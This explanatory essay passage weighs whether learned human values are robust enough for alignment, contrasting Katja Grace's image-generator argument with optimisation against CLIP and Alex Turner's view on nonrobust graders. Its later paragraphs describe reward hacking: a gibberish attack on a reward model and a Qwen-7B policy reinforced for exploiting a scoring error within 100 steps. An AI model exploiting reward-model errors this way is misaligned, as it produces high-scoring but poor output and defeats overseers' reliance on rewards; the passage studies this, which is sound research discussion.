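Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that AI systems might learn human values closely enough to avoid disaster. Some arguments for an AI catastrophe assume that a system with a slightly wrong idea of human values would produce terrible results. Grace pointed to image generators that have learned what human faces look like. A person writing a definition of a face might leave out something essential, such as the nose, but the generators' faces have noses and look right.

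Critics replied that an image generator draws typical faces, while an optimiser looks for the image that scores highest as a face, which may not be a face at all. Evidence from classifiers supports this point. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that matched descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" better than real photographs do, CLIP's best matches looked like noise.

Both observations can be true, because drawing a typical example of a learned concept is different from searching for an extreme one. Training a policy falls somewhere in between. The policy starts with typical responses and moves towards higher-scoring ones, so the outcome depends on how far it moves and which errors in the reward model it encounters.

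In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the worry about exploitable graders assumes a system that chooses whatever plan its internal grader scores highest, and he questioned whether a well-behaved system has to work this way. People with good values generally don't. Someone who cares about a friend doesn't look for the situation that would produce the strongest feeling of having helped. Their concern only has to guide them well in the situations they actually consider, even if some strange input could confuse it.

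On this view, a reward model can have serious errors and still help produce a good policy. A response that the policy never writes during training can't affect what it learns, however high its score would have been. The gibberish attack may have found errors in how the reward model scores such responses.

Turner's argument is less reassuring when training does reach an error, as it did within 100 steps with Qwen-7B, because training then reinforces the policy for exploiting it. The argument also doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling, where the system uses the reward model every time it responds, to pick the highest-scoring response.
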